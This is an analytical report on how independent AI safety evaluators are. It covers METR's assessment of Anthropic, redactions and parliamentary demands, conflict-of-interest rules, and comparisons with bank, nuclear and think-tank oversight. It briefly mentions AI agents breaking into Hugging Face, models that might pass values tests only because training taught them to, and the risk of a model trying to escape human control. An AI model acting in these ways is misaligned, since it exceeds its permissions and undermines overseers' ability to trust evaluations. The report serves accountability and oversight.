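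Outsiders can examine part of the reasoning. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines results from many tests, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But this estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analyzing the tests give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. The lowest figure would mean hardly any acceleration, and the highest would mean that Anthropic is making almost three years of progress in one.

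METR had other evidence to help it choose within that range, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. It used this right thoroughly and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redacted material was hard to describe without revealing it. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the missing material included indicators of algorithmic progress, detailed analyses of what might slow research down, and projections of future models' results.

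METR's forecast suffers most from these omissions. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. This may be the assessment's most important finding for a government, since it bears on how long officials have to prepare. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A reader who expects a shortage of computing power to slow Anthropic down soon cannot find out how METR dealt with that possibility.

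METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, with several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about what it meant. If the evidence had been clear, a summary from a reader everyone trusted might have been enough. A second reader, especially one who disagreed with METR from the start, would be most useful when the evidence is ambiguous. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

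Still, the public learned more than it would have without METR. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise carried on as before. The internal models' scores, which are now public, make that much harder to believe. Mowshowitz is deeply worried about the pace of AI development, but he praised Anthropic for allowing the study and would accept the redactions if it could not have happened without them.

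Missing evidence also makes it easier to repeat a headline number without its qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year ago. It omitted that the finding covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear goals and can be graded. Neither METR nor anyone else knows how far the gains extend to messier work.

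### What METR found in the August risk report

Access let METR make at least one discovery that no outsider could have made. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded a factor of two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup by a factor of 1.97.

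The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would have led most readers to imagine a larger gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

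This is fairly good evidence against the simplest charge of capture. METR was using free tokens from Anthropic when it said that Anthropic had understated something important, and Anthropic let it say so. Anthropic also gave METR this deeper access three months after METR had publicly criticized Anthropic's survey and reasoning. In the earlier illustration, an evaluator's decision to publish depended mainly on the chance that a critical report would end its access. At Anthropic, that chance now looks lower than a skeptic might have guessed, at least for criticism of this kind.

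METR has not yet reported a finding that would be very expensive for Anthropic. In both reviews, it agreed with the company that catastrophe was unlikely. Its finding that Anthropic's research is speeding up is awkward for the company's safety policy but hardly bad news for investors, and Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks later. The finding also supports Amodei's argument that the industry needs to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A conclusion that Anthropic should not release a finished model would be a much harder test.

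The delay is another weakness. METR's correction came out more than two months after the risk report, and officials who read the report in August had only Anthropic's wording to rely on. If AI research is moving at twice its former pace, as much progress now happens in two months as used to happen in four.

### The House of Commons asks for the full report

On November 27 the British MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, sent Anthropic a letter about the missing evidence. His committee had opened an inquiry into AI in September and questioned senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in October. According to Faisal, Byrne asked Anthropic to explain each redaction and to provide either the unredacted report or some other access to the omitted material. He gave the company a week to respond.

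Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), who heads its operations in the UK and Ireland, wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. She gave this one explanation for all the redactions. She also conceded the main objection to the redactions, that they make it "hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

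Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. White's letter had not really addressed this option. Anthropic's stated worry is that rival labs will learn from the material, but Byrne was asking the company to share it only with a handful of legislators. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, or similar demands from every other parliament, but White made neither argument.

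The exchange shows how an organization's duties to both sides can conflict. METR has promised Anthropic confidentiality, and the company can hold it to that promise. Part of METR's purpose is to give governments and the public an account they can check, but it has no contract with the committee that requires this, so confidentiality prevails when the two duties conflict. The committee can read METR's conclusions, and Anthropic agrees with them, but Byrne cannot ask a scientist of his choosing whether the evidence supports them. On the High Plains, by contrast, the farm adviser's county committee could see in its own fields whether the advice worked.

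METR could not easily have avoided this. If it had insisted on the right to show everything to legislators, Anthropic might have shared much less, and the committee would have had no report to ask about. But METR could try to negotiate a narrower right in its next agreement, such as letting one or two government scientists read the full evidence and say publicly whether they agree. In Britain, AISI would be an obvious candidate because it already handles labs' secrets and White's letter praises Anthropic's work with it.

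Even that relationship depends on the company's consent. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute for testing. Mowshowitz would like the US Congress to subpoena the company, which would legally require it to cooperate.

### Evidence or judgment?

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published six weeks before the Anthropic assessment, Cotra (2026) explained why this kind of secrecy is a problem. She is a researcher at METR but was writing for herself. She thinks it is too early to ask evaluators to "verify" labs' safety claims, because most of those claims are too vague to confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and a model may do well on a test of its values only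 because its training taught it to pass such tests. Cotra would rather have evaluators work like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risks, finding evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

Cotra gives three reasons for publishing the evidence as well as the verdict. Labs could copy one another's safety methods, which they now learn about mainly from public documents because competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share details in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could also judge the evaluators, which is the reason most relevant to capture. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one, and a lab can pick the friendliest evaluator without much embarrassment. Under Cotra's standard, readers would still have to trust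 that an evaluator was not lying, but they could make the difficult judgments themselves.

Cotra's example of how to do this comes from OpenAI. METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and its August report included an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. The same isn't true of METR's assessment of Anthropic. This doesn't show that OpenAI is the more open company, because the Hugging Face report was about a past attack on another organization that had its own view of events, whereas the Anthropic assessment was about how a lab speeds up its research.

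That difference is also the best argument against applying Cotra's standard everywhere. If a rival could use the redacted passages to speed up its research, publishing them would intensify a race that many people who want more transparency also want to slow down. Someone who cares only about safety could therefore support some of Anthropic's redactions. But someone who cares only about Anthropic's profits would make the same redactions and give the same reason, and an outsider cannot tell how many of the redactions protect only profits.

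METR could narrow the problem by sorting the evidence. Details of how a lab monitors its agents or tests their honesty would mostly help other labs be safer, so METR could press hard to publish them. Details of training methods are more dangerous to release, but METR could publish its own ratings of how necessary each redaction was, so readers would at least know where it disagreed with the lab. So far, METR has said that redactions matter, but it recorded Anthropic's reason for them without endorsing or disputing it.

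Partial disclosure can be quite useful. Cotra did not work on the Anthropic assessment, but after reading it alongside the company's safety policy, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A reader with her expertise could draw that conclusion from the parts that were disclosed, although she also had more reason than most to trust her colleagues' account of what was left out.

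### Access that a lab can withdraw

Gyges makes the more basic objection that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisors home if it dislikes their questions. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally, and nothing obvious stops it from ending the arrangement the same way.

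Anthropic has publicly promised ongoing access and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside evaluators. If it openly expelled METR after a harsh report, journalists and legislators would ask why. A reader who commented on METR's account of the four-lab pilot thought the evaluator needed the relationship more than the company needed the evaluation. That was probably true in the spring, but it is a bit less true now that labs have made such promises. Anthropic could still keep its promise while replacing METR with another evaluator, including one it pays.

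A lab also has milder ways to show its displeasure. It can decline a request for data, as Anthropic was free to do throughout the November assessment. It can take three weeks to answer a question, or say that the best-informed engineer is too busy for an interview. Each of these might have an innocent explanation, and an evaluator would look petty complaining about them one at a time. METR could make the pattern visible without revealing trade secrets by publishing how many requests a lab granted, declined or left unanswered.

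Gyges also doubts that METR has enough people. The November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks to study one question at one company. Amodei's proposal would have evaluators continuously check whether a lab follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training process as well as its finished models. Even six people would have to choose which parts to look at, and they would depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them where to start.

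Other labs could not all copy the arrangement at once, because few organizations have the necessary skills. This gives METR some bargaining power, since a lab that wants a respected evaluator has few alternatives. It also makes one evaluator's concessions more harmful to everyone else. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If it accepts a silent exit or a broad redaction right from one of them, the others will expect the same, and the next evaluator to negotiate with a lab will probably start from those terms.

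## Do personal ties and job moves weaken an evaluator's independence?

They can, and evidence from credit rating agencies suggests that the risk is greatest when someone hopes to work for the company they are judging. Friendships and past jobs are harder to assess, because most people able to test a frontier model have some connection to a lab. Evaluators who work inside a lab will also form new ties there.

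### The ties on record

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosted some lab staff. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, thinks it understates the problem. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered conflicted, and that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would help because the disclosure omits how many staff have such ties and whether they assess their friends' employers.

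People also move between labs and evaluators. Curi (2026) reported for Axios, in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that an Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. Bak-Coleman (2026) gives more examples in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One researcher left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's report on four labs, including OpenAI. Another advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and contributed to its published safety documentation for GPT-4o, then coauthored a report on that model for Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator.

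The family tie that drew the most attention involves one of the lead outside investigators of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whose spouse then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR published its report on the break-in in August, and Axios reported the appointment on September 9. A METR spokesperson told Axios that the appointment came after the investigation had concluded. That timing would rule out the most serious version of the charge, that the investigator was judging a company while a spouse sat on its foundation's board, but it does not show when discussions about the seat began. Axios reported no evidence that the marriage affected the findings.

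During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one of the evaluators was in talks with the company about a job. This is probably the most troubling case, though it sounds the most ordinary. Bak-Coleman learned of it from METR's own disclosures in the report.

### In a small field, everyone knows everyone

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing safety groups are too close to the top labs, according to Curi. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported for NPR that many people question the field's independence. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

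A good argument for hiring evaluators from labs is that a former employee might already know which logs exist and which internal reports people take seriously. Former employees can also be harsher than strangers, particularly if they left over a disagreement about safety. That would be a bias too, and a lab could fairly complain about it.

The argument is weaker for deciding who works on a particular assessment. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, so it could sometimes give an inquiry to someone else when a staff member's spouse or last employer is involved. But the teams are small, and losing one person could have weakened the Anthropic assessment considerably.

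The field's small size explains why an evaluator knows people at Anthropic, but it is an even poorer excuse for discussing a job with them before the report is out, because the evaluator could wait.

### What AEF-1 requires

Evaluators have tried to write common rules for these situations. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group whose funding Bak-Coleman mapped, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent tests of AI systems. METR says it contributed to the standard, and was also among the first to adopt it. Four provisions deal with conflicts of interest:

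- Clause 2.2 covers control. The company whose system is under test must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator."
- Clause 2.4 sets a general duty. The evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation."
- Clause 2.4(3) covers ownership, and requires an evaluator to disclose an equity stake that a competitor of the tested company holds in it.
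- Clause 2.4(5) covers employment. It asks whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors."

Evaluators answer the more specific questions in a checklist. Bak-Coleman complains that the document is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one. He also says that its 39 references omit the large literature on conflicts of interest, and that about a third of them are to the authors' own work. His more serious objections are about what the checklist leaves out.

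### Past jobs

Bak-Coleman is right that the employment question has no look-back period. Someone could leave OpenAI on Friday, start testing its models on Monday, and truthfully answer that they do not work there. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. Some rules cover a shorter period. The clinical research company Emmes, for example, counts payments from the previous twelve months in its *Financial Conflict of Interest (FCOI) in Research Policy*.

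METR's checklist for the four-lab report did not mention the researcher who had come from OpenAI. A recent job at the company under test is an obvious potential conflict, so the general duty in clause 2.4 of AEF-1 arguably covers it. But people filling in a checklist tend to answer the questions on it, so a general duty is a poor substitute for a specific question.

A look-back rule would place little burden on evaluators if it worked like the one at *PNAS*, where authors who disclose an old job can still publish. In December 2026, a 48-month window would reach back almost to the launch of ChatGPT and cover a large share of the people who have ever worked on frontier models. Evaluators would lose many of their best staff if they had to exclude everyone with such a job, whereas a disclosure rule would let them keep those people and let readers decide how much each job mattered.

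### Job offers

The checklist's employment question also does not cover job offers. METR accurately answered "no" to it for the Anthropic assessment because the evaluator in talks with Anthropic did not yet work there. METR disclosed the talks anyway. Bak-Coleman has therefore identified a gap in the checklist, but the case does not show that METR hid anything.

METR's own policy is broader than the checklist because it uses a reasonable-outsider test instead of a list of situations. Bak-Coleman applied this test to the evaluators' funding, but it can also cover a job offer, an old employer, a close friend or a marriage. METR says that it tries to remove conflicts where possible and discloses any that remain in its reports. However, METR itself decides what a reasonable outsider would think, and people whose friends work at labs may find such friendships unremarkable, which would be a form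 of the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators.

The American accounting profession's code of conduct requires a financial auditor who starts discussing a job with a client while working on its audit to promptly tell the audit firm and stop working on the audit. The auditor can return only once the job is no longer a possibility, and the firm may have to review the work already done. Under that rule, disclosure alone would not have been enough, and METR would have had to take the evaluator off the Anthropic assessment even if that delayed the report.

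Apollo Research, another evaluator, has rules somewhat closer to the auditors'. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars anyone with a financial interest in an organization from taking part in its evaluation. A job offer that includes shares would seem to count as a financial interest, although the published rules do not mention jobs.

### Competitors and relatives

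Bak-Coleman's third objection is that AEF-1 does not bar a competitor of the tested company from controlling the evaluator. Clause 2.2 applies only to the company under test, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic without violating the clause. The evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held, but disclosure would be a weak remedy if a rival were in charge. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further in one respect. It says frontier AI companies should not own or govern evaluators that work inside labs.

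Bak-Coleman's example is weaker than the objection. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. He acknowledges that the announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds its stake. The effect on Goodfire's judgment is also hard to predict. A harsh report on OpenAI might please Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, but Goodfire presumably wants to keep working with OpenAI.

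Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who leaves a lab, gives his shares to a sister who still works there, and then assesses the lab. No specific question in the AEF-1 checklist covers this case. Established rules can have a similar gap. Emmes' policy, for example, covers the financial interests of researchers, their spouses and their dependent children, but not those of a sister. A rule that covered every relative and friend would be intrusive and hard to enforce, which is one reason to have a general test like METR's as well as a checklist.

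Outsiders would struggle to verify compliance even with a better checklist. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) used AEF-1 to study twelve evaluation projects, but the contracts were not public, so the researchers had to judge independence from observable signs. Conversations about jobs leave even fewer public traces than contracts do.

### What happened when rating analysts changed jobs

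Credit rating analysts are a better source of evidence on how a job prospect affects someone's judgment. They often leave to work for companies whose debt they have rated, or for banks that sell securities they have rated. Researchers can compare their ratings with other agencies' ratings and with what later happened to the borrowers.

*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examines analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. It compares each analyst's ratings of the future employer with other agencies' ratings of the same company, before and during the period leading up to the move. In that period, the departing analysts became more generous than the other agencies, which should also have noticed any improvement in the company's finances. The inflated ratings also became less informative about the companies' credit quality. The analysts did not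 inflate their ratings of other companies.

Elisabeth Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, reached a more favorable conclusion about the same kind of career move. Kempf linked the careers of Moody's analysts to the complex securities they had rated, such as bonds backed by mortgages. Investment banks were more likely to hire analysts whose ratings had been more accurate. An analyst who hoped to work at a bank therefore had a reason to rate securities accurately.

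Both findings can be true. Early in their careers, analysts do not know which bank might hire them, so the best way to impress banks is to build a record of sound judgments. Once a particular company seems likely to hire them, they can gain by pleasing it, which fits the finding that departing analysts favored only their future employers. The studies also covered different markets, and a bank hiring someone to analyze mortgage bonds may value skill more than a company that wants a better rating does.

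AI evaluators probably have incentives both to be rigorous and to please labs that might hire them. Labs need people who can find flaws in models, so an evaluator who discovers a dangerous behavior that others missed may become more employable. But a lab could value that skill and still prefer to hear about the flaw in private. AI evaluators also build a reputation for accuracy more slowly than credit analysts, whose ratings can be checked against whether borrowers repay their bonds. An evaluator who calls the risk of catastrophe "very low" may never find out whether that was right.

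The job talks at Anthropic resemble the first study more than the second, because the evaluator had a specific employer in view. METR advertises base salaries that compete with the top labs', which should make a move less tempting, but a nonprofit has no shares to offer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator hopes for a job with $2 million in shares and thinks a harsh report would cut the chance of getting it by ten percentage points. The report would then cost the evaluator $200,000 on average. The evaluator's current employer might lose nothing, so a staff member can have a strong reason to be gentle even when the organization does not fear for its access.

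None of this shows that the talks changed METR's findings. A team wrote the assessment, which limits one person's influence, and the study of rating analysts found an average effect, which may not apply to every analyst. The evidence does suggest that job talks deserve at least as much attention as past jobs, which AEF-1's checklist also omits. Since 2010, US law has required credit rating agencies to check whether a conflict of interest influenced a rating when an analyst who helped produce it joins the rated company within a year.

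### Bank examiners at the New York Fed

An evaluator can list job offers and old friendships before starting work. Ties that form during the work are harder to manage, and they matter more now that METR's staff have desks at Anthropic. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is useful, although the history of bank supervision is less encouraging than he may have intended.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises many of the largest American banks and has stationed teams of examiners in their offices. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why it had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. In a confidential report, Beim blamed much of the failure on the New York Fed's culture. Staff were afraid to speak up, deferred to the banks, and watered down warnings while trying to reach a consensus. One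 employee told Beim's team that they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Beim recommended hiring more outspoken examiners and encouraging them to disagree.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2011 as part of a new group of expert examiners and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio program *This American Life* published excerpts in 2014. In one, examiners had just met with Goldman about a deal with the Spanish bank Santander that troubled some of them. One examiner worried that if they seemed critical, Goldman would be less willing to tell them about such deals in future. An AI evaluator could easily reason the same way about a lab, even without a friend or a job offer there.

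Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Segarra said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012 for refusing. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding. A judge dismissed her lawsuit because the law it relied on did not protect this kind of complaint, so no court decided whose account was true.

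This evidence is limited because Beim's interviewees were looking back after the financial crisis and Segarra chose which meetings to record. Neither source shows that examiners stationed inside a bank were more deferential than they would have been at headquarters. Still, some New York Fed staff hesitated to use legal powers that METR doesn't have. An evaluator that can only publish reports, and needs the lab's cooperation for the next one, has more reason to hesitate to criticize the lab.

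A 2004 statute generally requires senior examiners who leave a federal bank regulator to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw, but no such law applies to AI evaluators.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants

Bak-Coleman sees the resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants as another model for embedded evaluators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began the program in the late 1970s and expanded it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It usually assigns at least two inspectors to work full time at each operating plant.

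The NRC's rules give these inspectors the same access as regular plant employees, in much the same words that AI labs now use. The plant's owner must also provide free office space and must not let staff warn one another that an inspector is coming. Anthropic says that independent evaluators should not depend operationally on the company they assess, yet METR's team uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Nuclear inspectors also use the owner's offices, but the owner cannot take them back after a bad report, whereas Anthropic decides whether METR stays.

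The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one site to stop them from becoming too attached to a plant. It also bars them from owning shares in the companies that run the plants. Two inspectors can check each other's judgment, and their supervisors work elsewhere and visit from time to time.

These precautions did not prevent a serious failure at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years without the resident inspectors recognizing it. The NRC had also let the plant run about six weeks past the date by which its staff had wanted the reactor inspected. The agency's inspector general later concluded that a wish to spare the owner expense had strongly influenced this decision. Moving inspectors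 between plants would not have changed the decision, because it was made at headquarters.

AI evaluators would need a shorter limit on tours than the seven years used for nuclear inspectors, which is longer than Anthropic has existed. A tour of about a year might suit a field that changes this quickly, but the evaluator would spend much of it learning how the lab works. Rotation would also create a confidentiality problem that nuclear inspectors largely avoid. METR could in principle move people between labs, but OpenAI might not want to give employee-like access to someone who has just spent a year working with Anthropic's confidential information.

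## How independent are RAND and the think tanks that advise on AI?

RAND, a nonprofit research institution, gets about 70% of its revenue from the US federal government and less than 1% from companies. By that measure, AI labs have very little influence over it. But philanthropists pay for much of its AI work. One of the main donors is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from an early investor in Anthropic and his wife. RAND does much of its government work through federally funded research and development centers, which must follow federal rules on independence, but those rules do not cover its donor-funded AI centers.

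### The rules for an FFRDC

A university, a nonprofit or a company can run an FFRDC for a government agency, called the sponsor. An agency may create one only for a long-term research need that its own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet as effectively. The rules are in Part 35 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing code, which the Trump administration began rewriting in 2025. Defense contracting officers have used the new text since February 1, 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 35*. The table lists the main provisions of the new text, *FAR Overhaul*.

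| Rule | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsoring agreement of up to five years, which the agency can renew | Constant bidding for contracts, which would drive good staff away | Whether the sponsor will renew |
| Special access to data, staff and facilities, including suppliers' trade secrets | Advice from people who have seen only public information | Data from companies that are not government suppliers |
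| Objectivity, no organizational conflicts of interest, and full disclosure to the sponsor | A stake in the industry under study | Bias toward the sponsor, and disclosure to anyone else |
| No competing with other organizations for federal contracts | Use of privileged information to win business | The parent organization, which may still compete |
| A full review before each renewal | Centers that outlive their purpose | Who checks the sponsor, which carries out the review |

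The last rule matters most for independence. The sponsor must consider how well the center has maintained its objectivity, so an agency that dislikes a finding also evaluates the center that produced it. If the agency withdraws its sponsorship and no other agency takes over, the center has to wind down. Part 35 also gives the center no right to publish a study against the sponsor's wishes, though their agreement could include one.

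The agency must also make sure the government has people who can judge the center's work. This guards against the moral hazard that Braun and Guston described. This condition would be awkward for AI, because the government's shortage of such people is a large part of the case for creating a center.

The organization behind a center can survive losing its sponsor. The Office of Technology Assessment's *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development* (1995), a background paper for Congress, reports that more than 70 defense centers had existed since the Second World War and that ten remained. Most of the others had lost their official status but continued in some other form.

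### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

RAND began in 1946 as a project inside Douglas Aircraft, with $10 million from the Army Air Forces to study intercontinental warfare. Personal ties eased the arrangement, since a son of the commanding general, Henry "Hap" Arnold, had married Donald Douglas's daughter. Rival manufacturers worried about a conflict of interest. Douglas was unhappy too, because it believed the government was denying it contracts to look fair. In 1948 RAND became an independent nonprofit, with initial funding from the Ford Foundation.

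The split removed the company's influence but not the Air Force's, whose contract remained RAND's main source of work for some time. The Air Force did make some effort to limit its own interference, and wanted the researchers far from Washington so that officers would not interrupt them with routine requests. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, such centers owed their reputation as honest brokers at least as much to their distance from customers as to their distance from industry. Officers may find it hard to criticize equipment that their own commander ordered.

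RAND learned early that a sponsor could take work elsewhere. In 1948 the Air Force decided that RAND's research on air defense would not meet its requirements or schedules. The military services instead asked MIT to set up a laboratory, which became Lincoln Laboratory. RAND kept its contract and continued its analytic work on air defense. The disagreement was over the kind of research the Air Force needed, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a sponsor dislikes a conclusion.

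A better test came in the early 1950s, when a RAND team under Albert Wohlstetter concluded that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force at its overseas bases. Strategic Air Command did not welcome the finding, because it had built its war plans around those bases. The team gave dozens of briefings, and in 1953 the Air Force accepted its main recommendation, to use the overseas bases mostly for refueling. RAND kept the contract and gained considerable prestige. It helped that the Air Force was divided, since headquarters staff in Washington could side with RAND against the command. The Air Force also needed to know the answer, because its own bombers were at risk.

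The Army's equivalent of RAND, the Operations Research Office at Johns Hopkins University, had more trouble with its sponsor. Its researchers wanted to study all aspects of warfare, while the Army mostly wanted help with logistics and supply. The relationship stayed troubled until 1961, when the Army ended the contract and moved the work to a new nonprofit. Both organizations had one dominant military sponsor, so their different fortunes owed a lot to how much independence each sponsor would tolerate.

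### Who pays RAND now

RAND has since diversified its funding. RAND's *How We're Funded* reports revenue of $469.7 million in the 2025 fiscal year. The Air Force supplied $55.7 million of that, or about 12%, and all federal agencies together supplied $334.2 million. RAND could therefore survive losing any one agency's funding. But it runs four FFRDCs, one each for the Air Force, the Army, the Office of the Secretary of War and the Department of Homeland Security, and each center depends on its sponsor for its existence.

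RAND's main AI centers are in a different division, RAND Global and Emerging Risks. They include the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, which studies topics such as AI's energy needs and its use in biology, and the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. The division's supporters include Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn and the Audacious Project. Some of the Audacious money pays for Canary, the testing project RAND shares with METR. RAND's part of that money is presumably about $21 million.

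Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave RAND $16 million for this work in 2023. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records most of that sum, a single gift of $10.5 million in October. Open Philanthropy added $2.5 million in 2024 for policy training and research, and later $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, a forerunner of the current AI center. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025. These gifts total $27 million, which is about 2% of RAND's revenue over three years but a large sum for a few new centers.

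At least the last four gifts were for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. This kept the donor, Open Philanthropy, from commissioning particular studies, but it also made the money depend on the donor's confidence in Matheny. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was impressed by his earlier work in government and at another think tank. More generally, RAND says that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its research questions, so a donor can influence which topics RAND studies without influencing its findings.

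Direct funding from AI companies looks small. RAND received $2.9 million from the whole private sector in fiscal 2025. RAND's list of funders includes Microsoft's Dutch arm but not Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The list omits anyone who gave less than $100,000 and does not show how much each funder gave.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and safety tests. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions.

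In September 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the top Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, repeated these reports in a hostile letter to Matheny. Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies, and that it contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, the director of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, had made to Congress a few weeks before Biden signed it. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order.

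Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He also wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, but Matheny had left it in December 2023. However, Matheny was still a trustee while the White House was drafting the order. Trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, so he had no obvious financial interest. The overlap would still make a reasonable outsider question his independence, and a duty to the company is a conflict even when no money is involved.

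The claim that the order served the big labs is harder to judge. Stigler's theory would predict rules that burden newcomers. The reporting threshold in section 4 was so high that the rules would at first have applied mainly to the largest developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But those companies could also handle the paperwork most easily, and the threshold, which looked high in 2023, might have caught smaller rivals later. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before anyone could see whether it would.

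The FFRDC safeguards would not have settled the matter. The duty to avoid conflicts of interest applies to FFRDCs, and Alstott's center was not one. RAND's own policy is not to advocate for specific policies. Choosing which developers must report, and what they must report, is a policy choice, though a spokesperson could call drafting text at officials' request technical help. Gieryn's scientists likewise made policy choices when they called a contested question purely technical.

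### Congress questions RAND's evidence

RAND also came under pressure from the House science committee. On December 14, 2023, the committee's Republican and Democratic leaders, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, and other members wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had just created the US AI Safety Institute. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023), they were concerned that the institute might fund outside organizations whose research was not transparent enough. They criticized a preliminary RAND report on AI and biological attacks.

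RAND published the follow-up study six weeks later and announced it in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). Teams of experts played terrorists planning a large biological attack. Some teams could use a chatbot and the internet, while others had only the internet. The plans made with a chatbot were not significantly more workable than those made without one.

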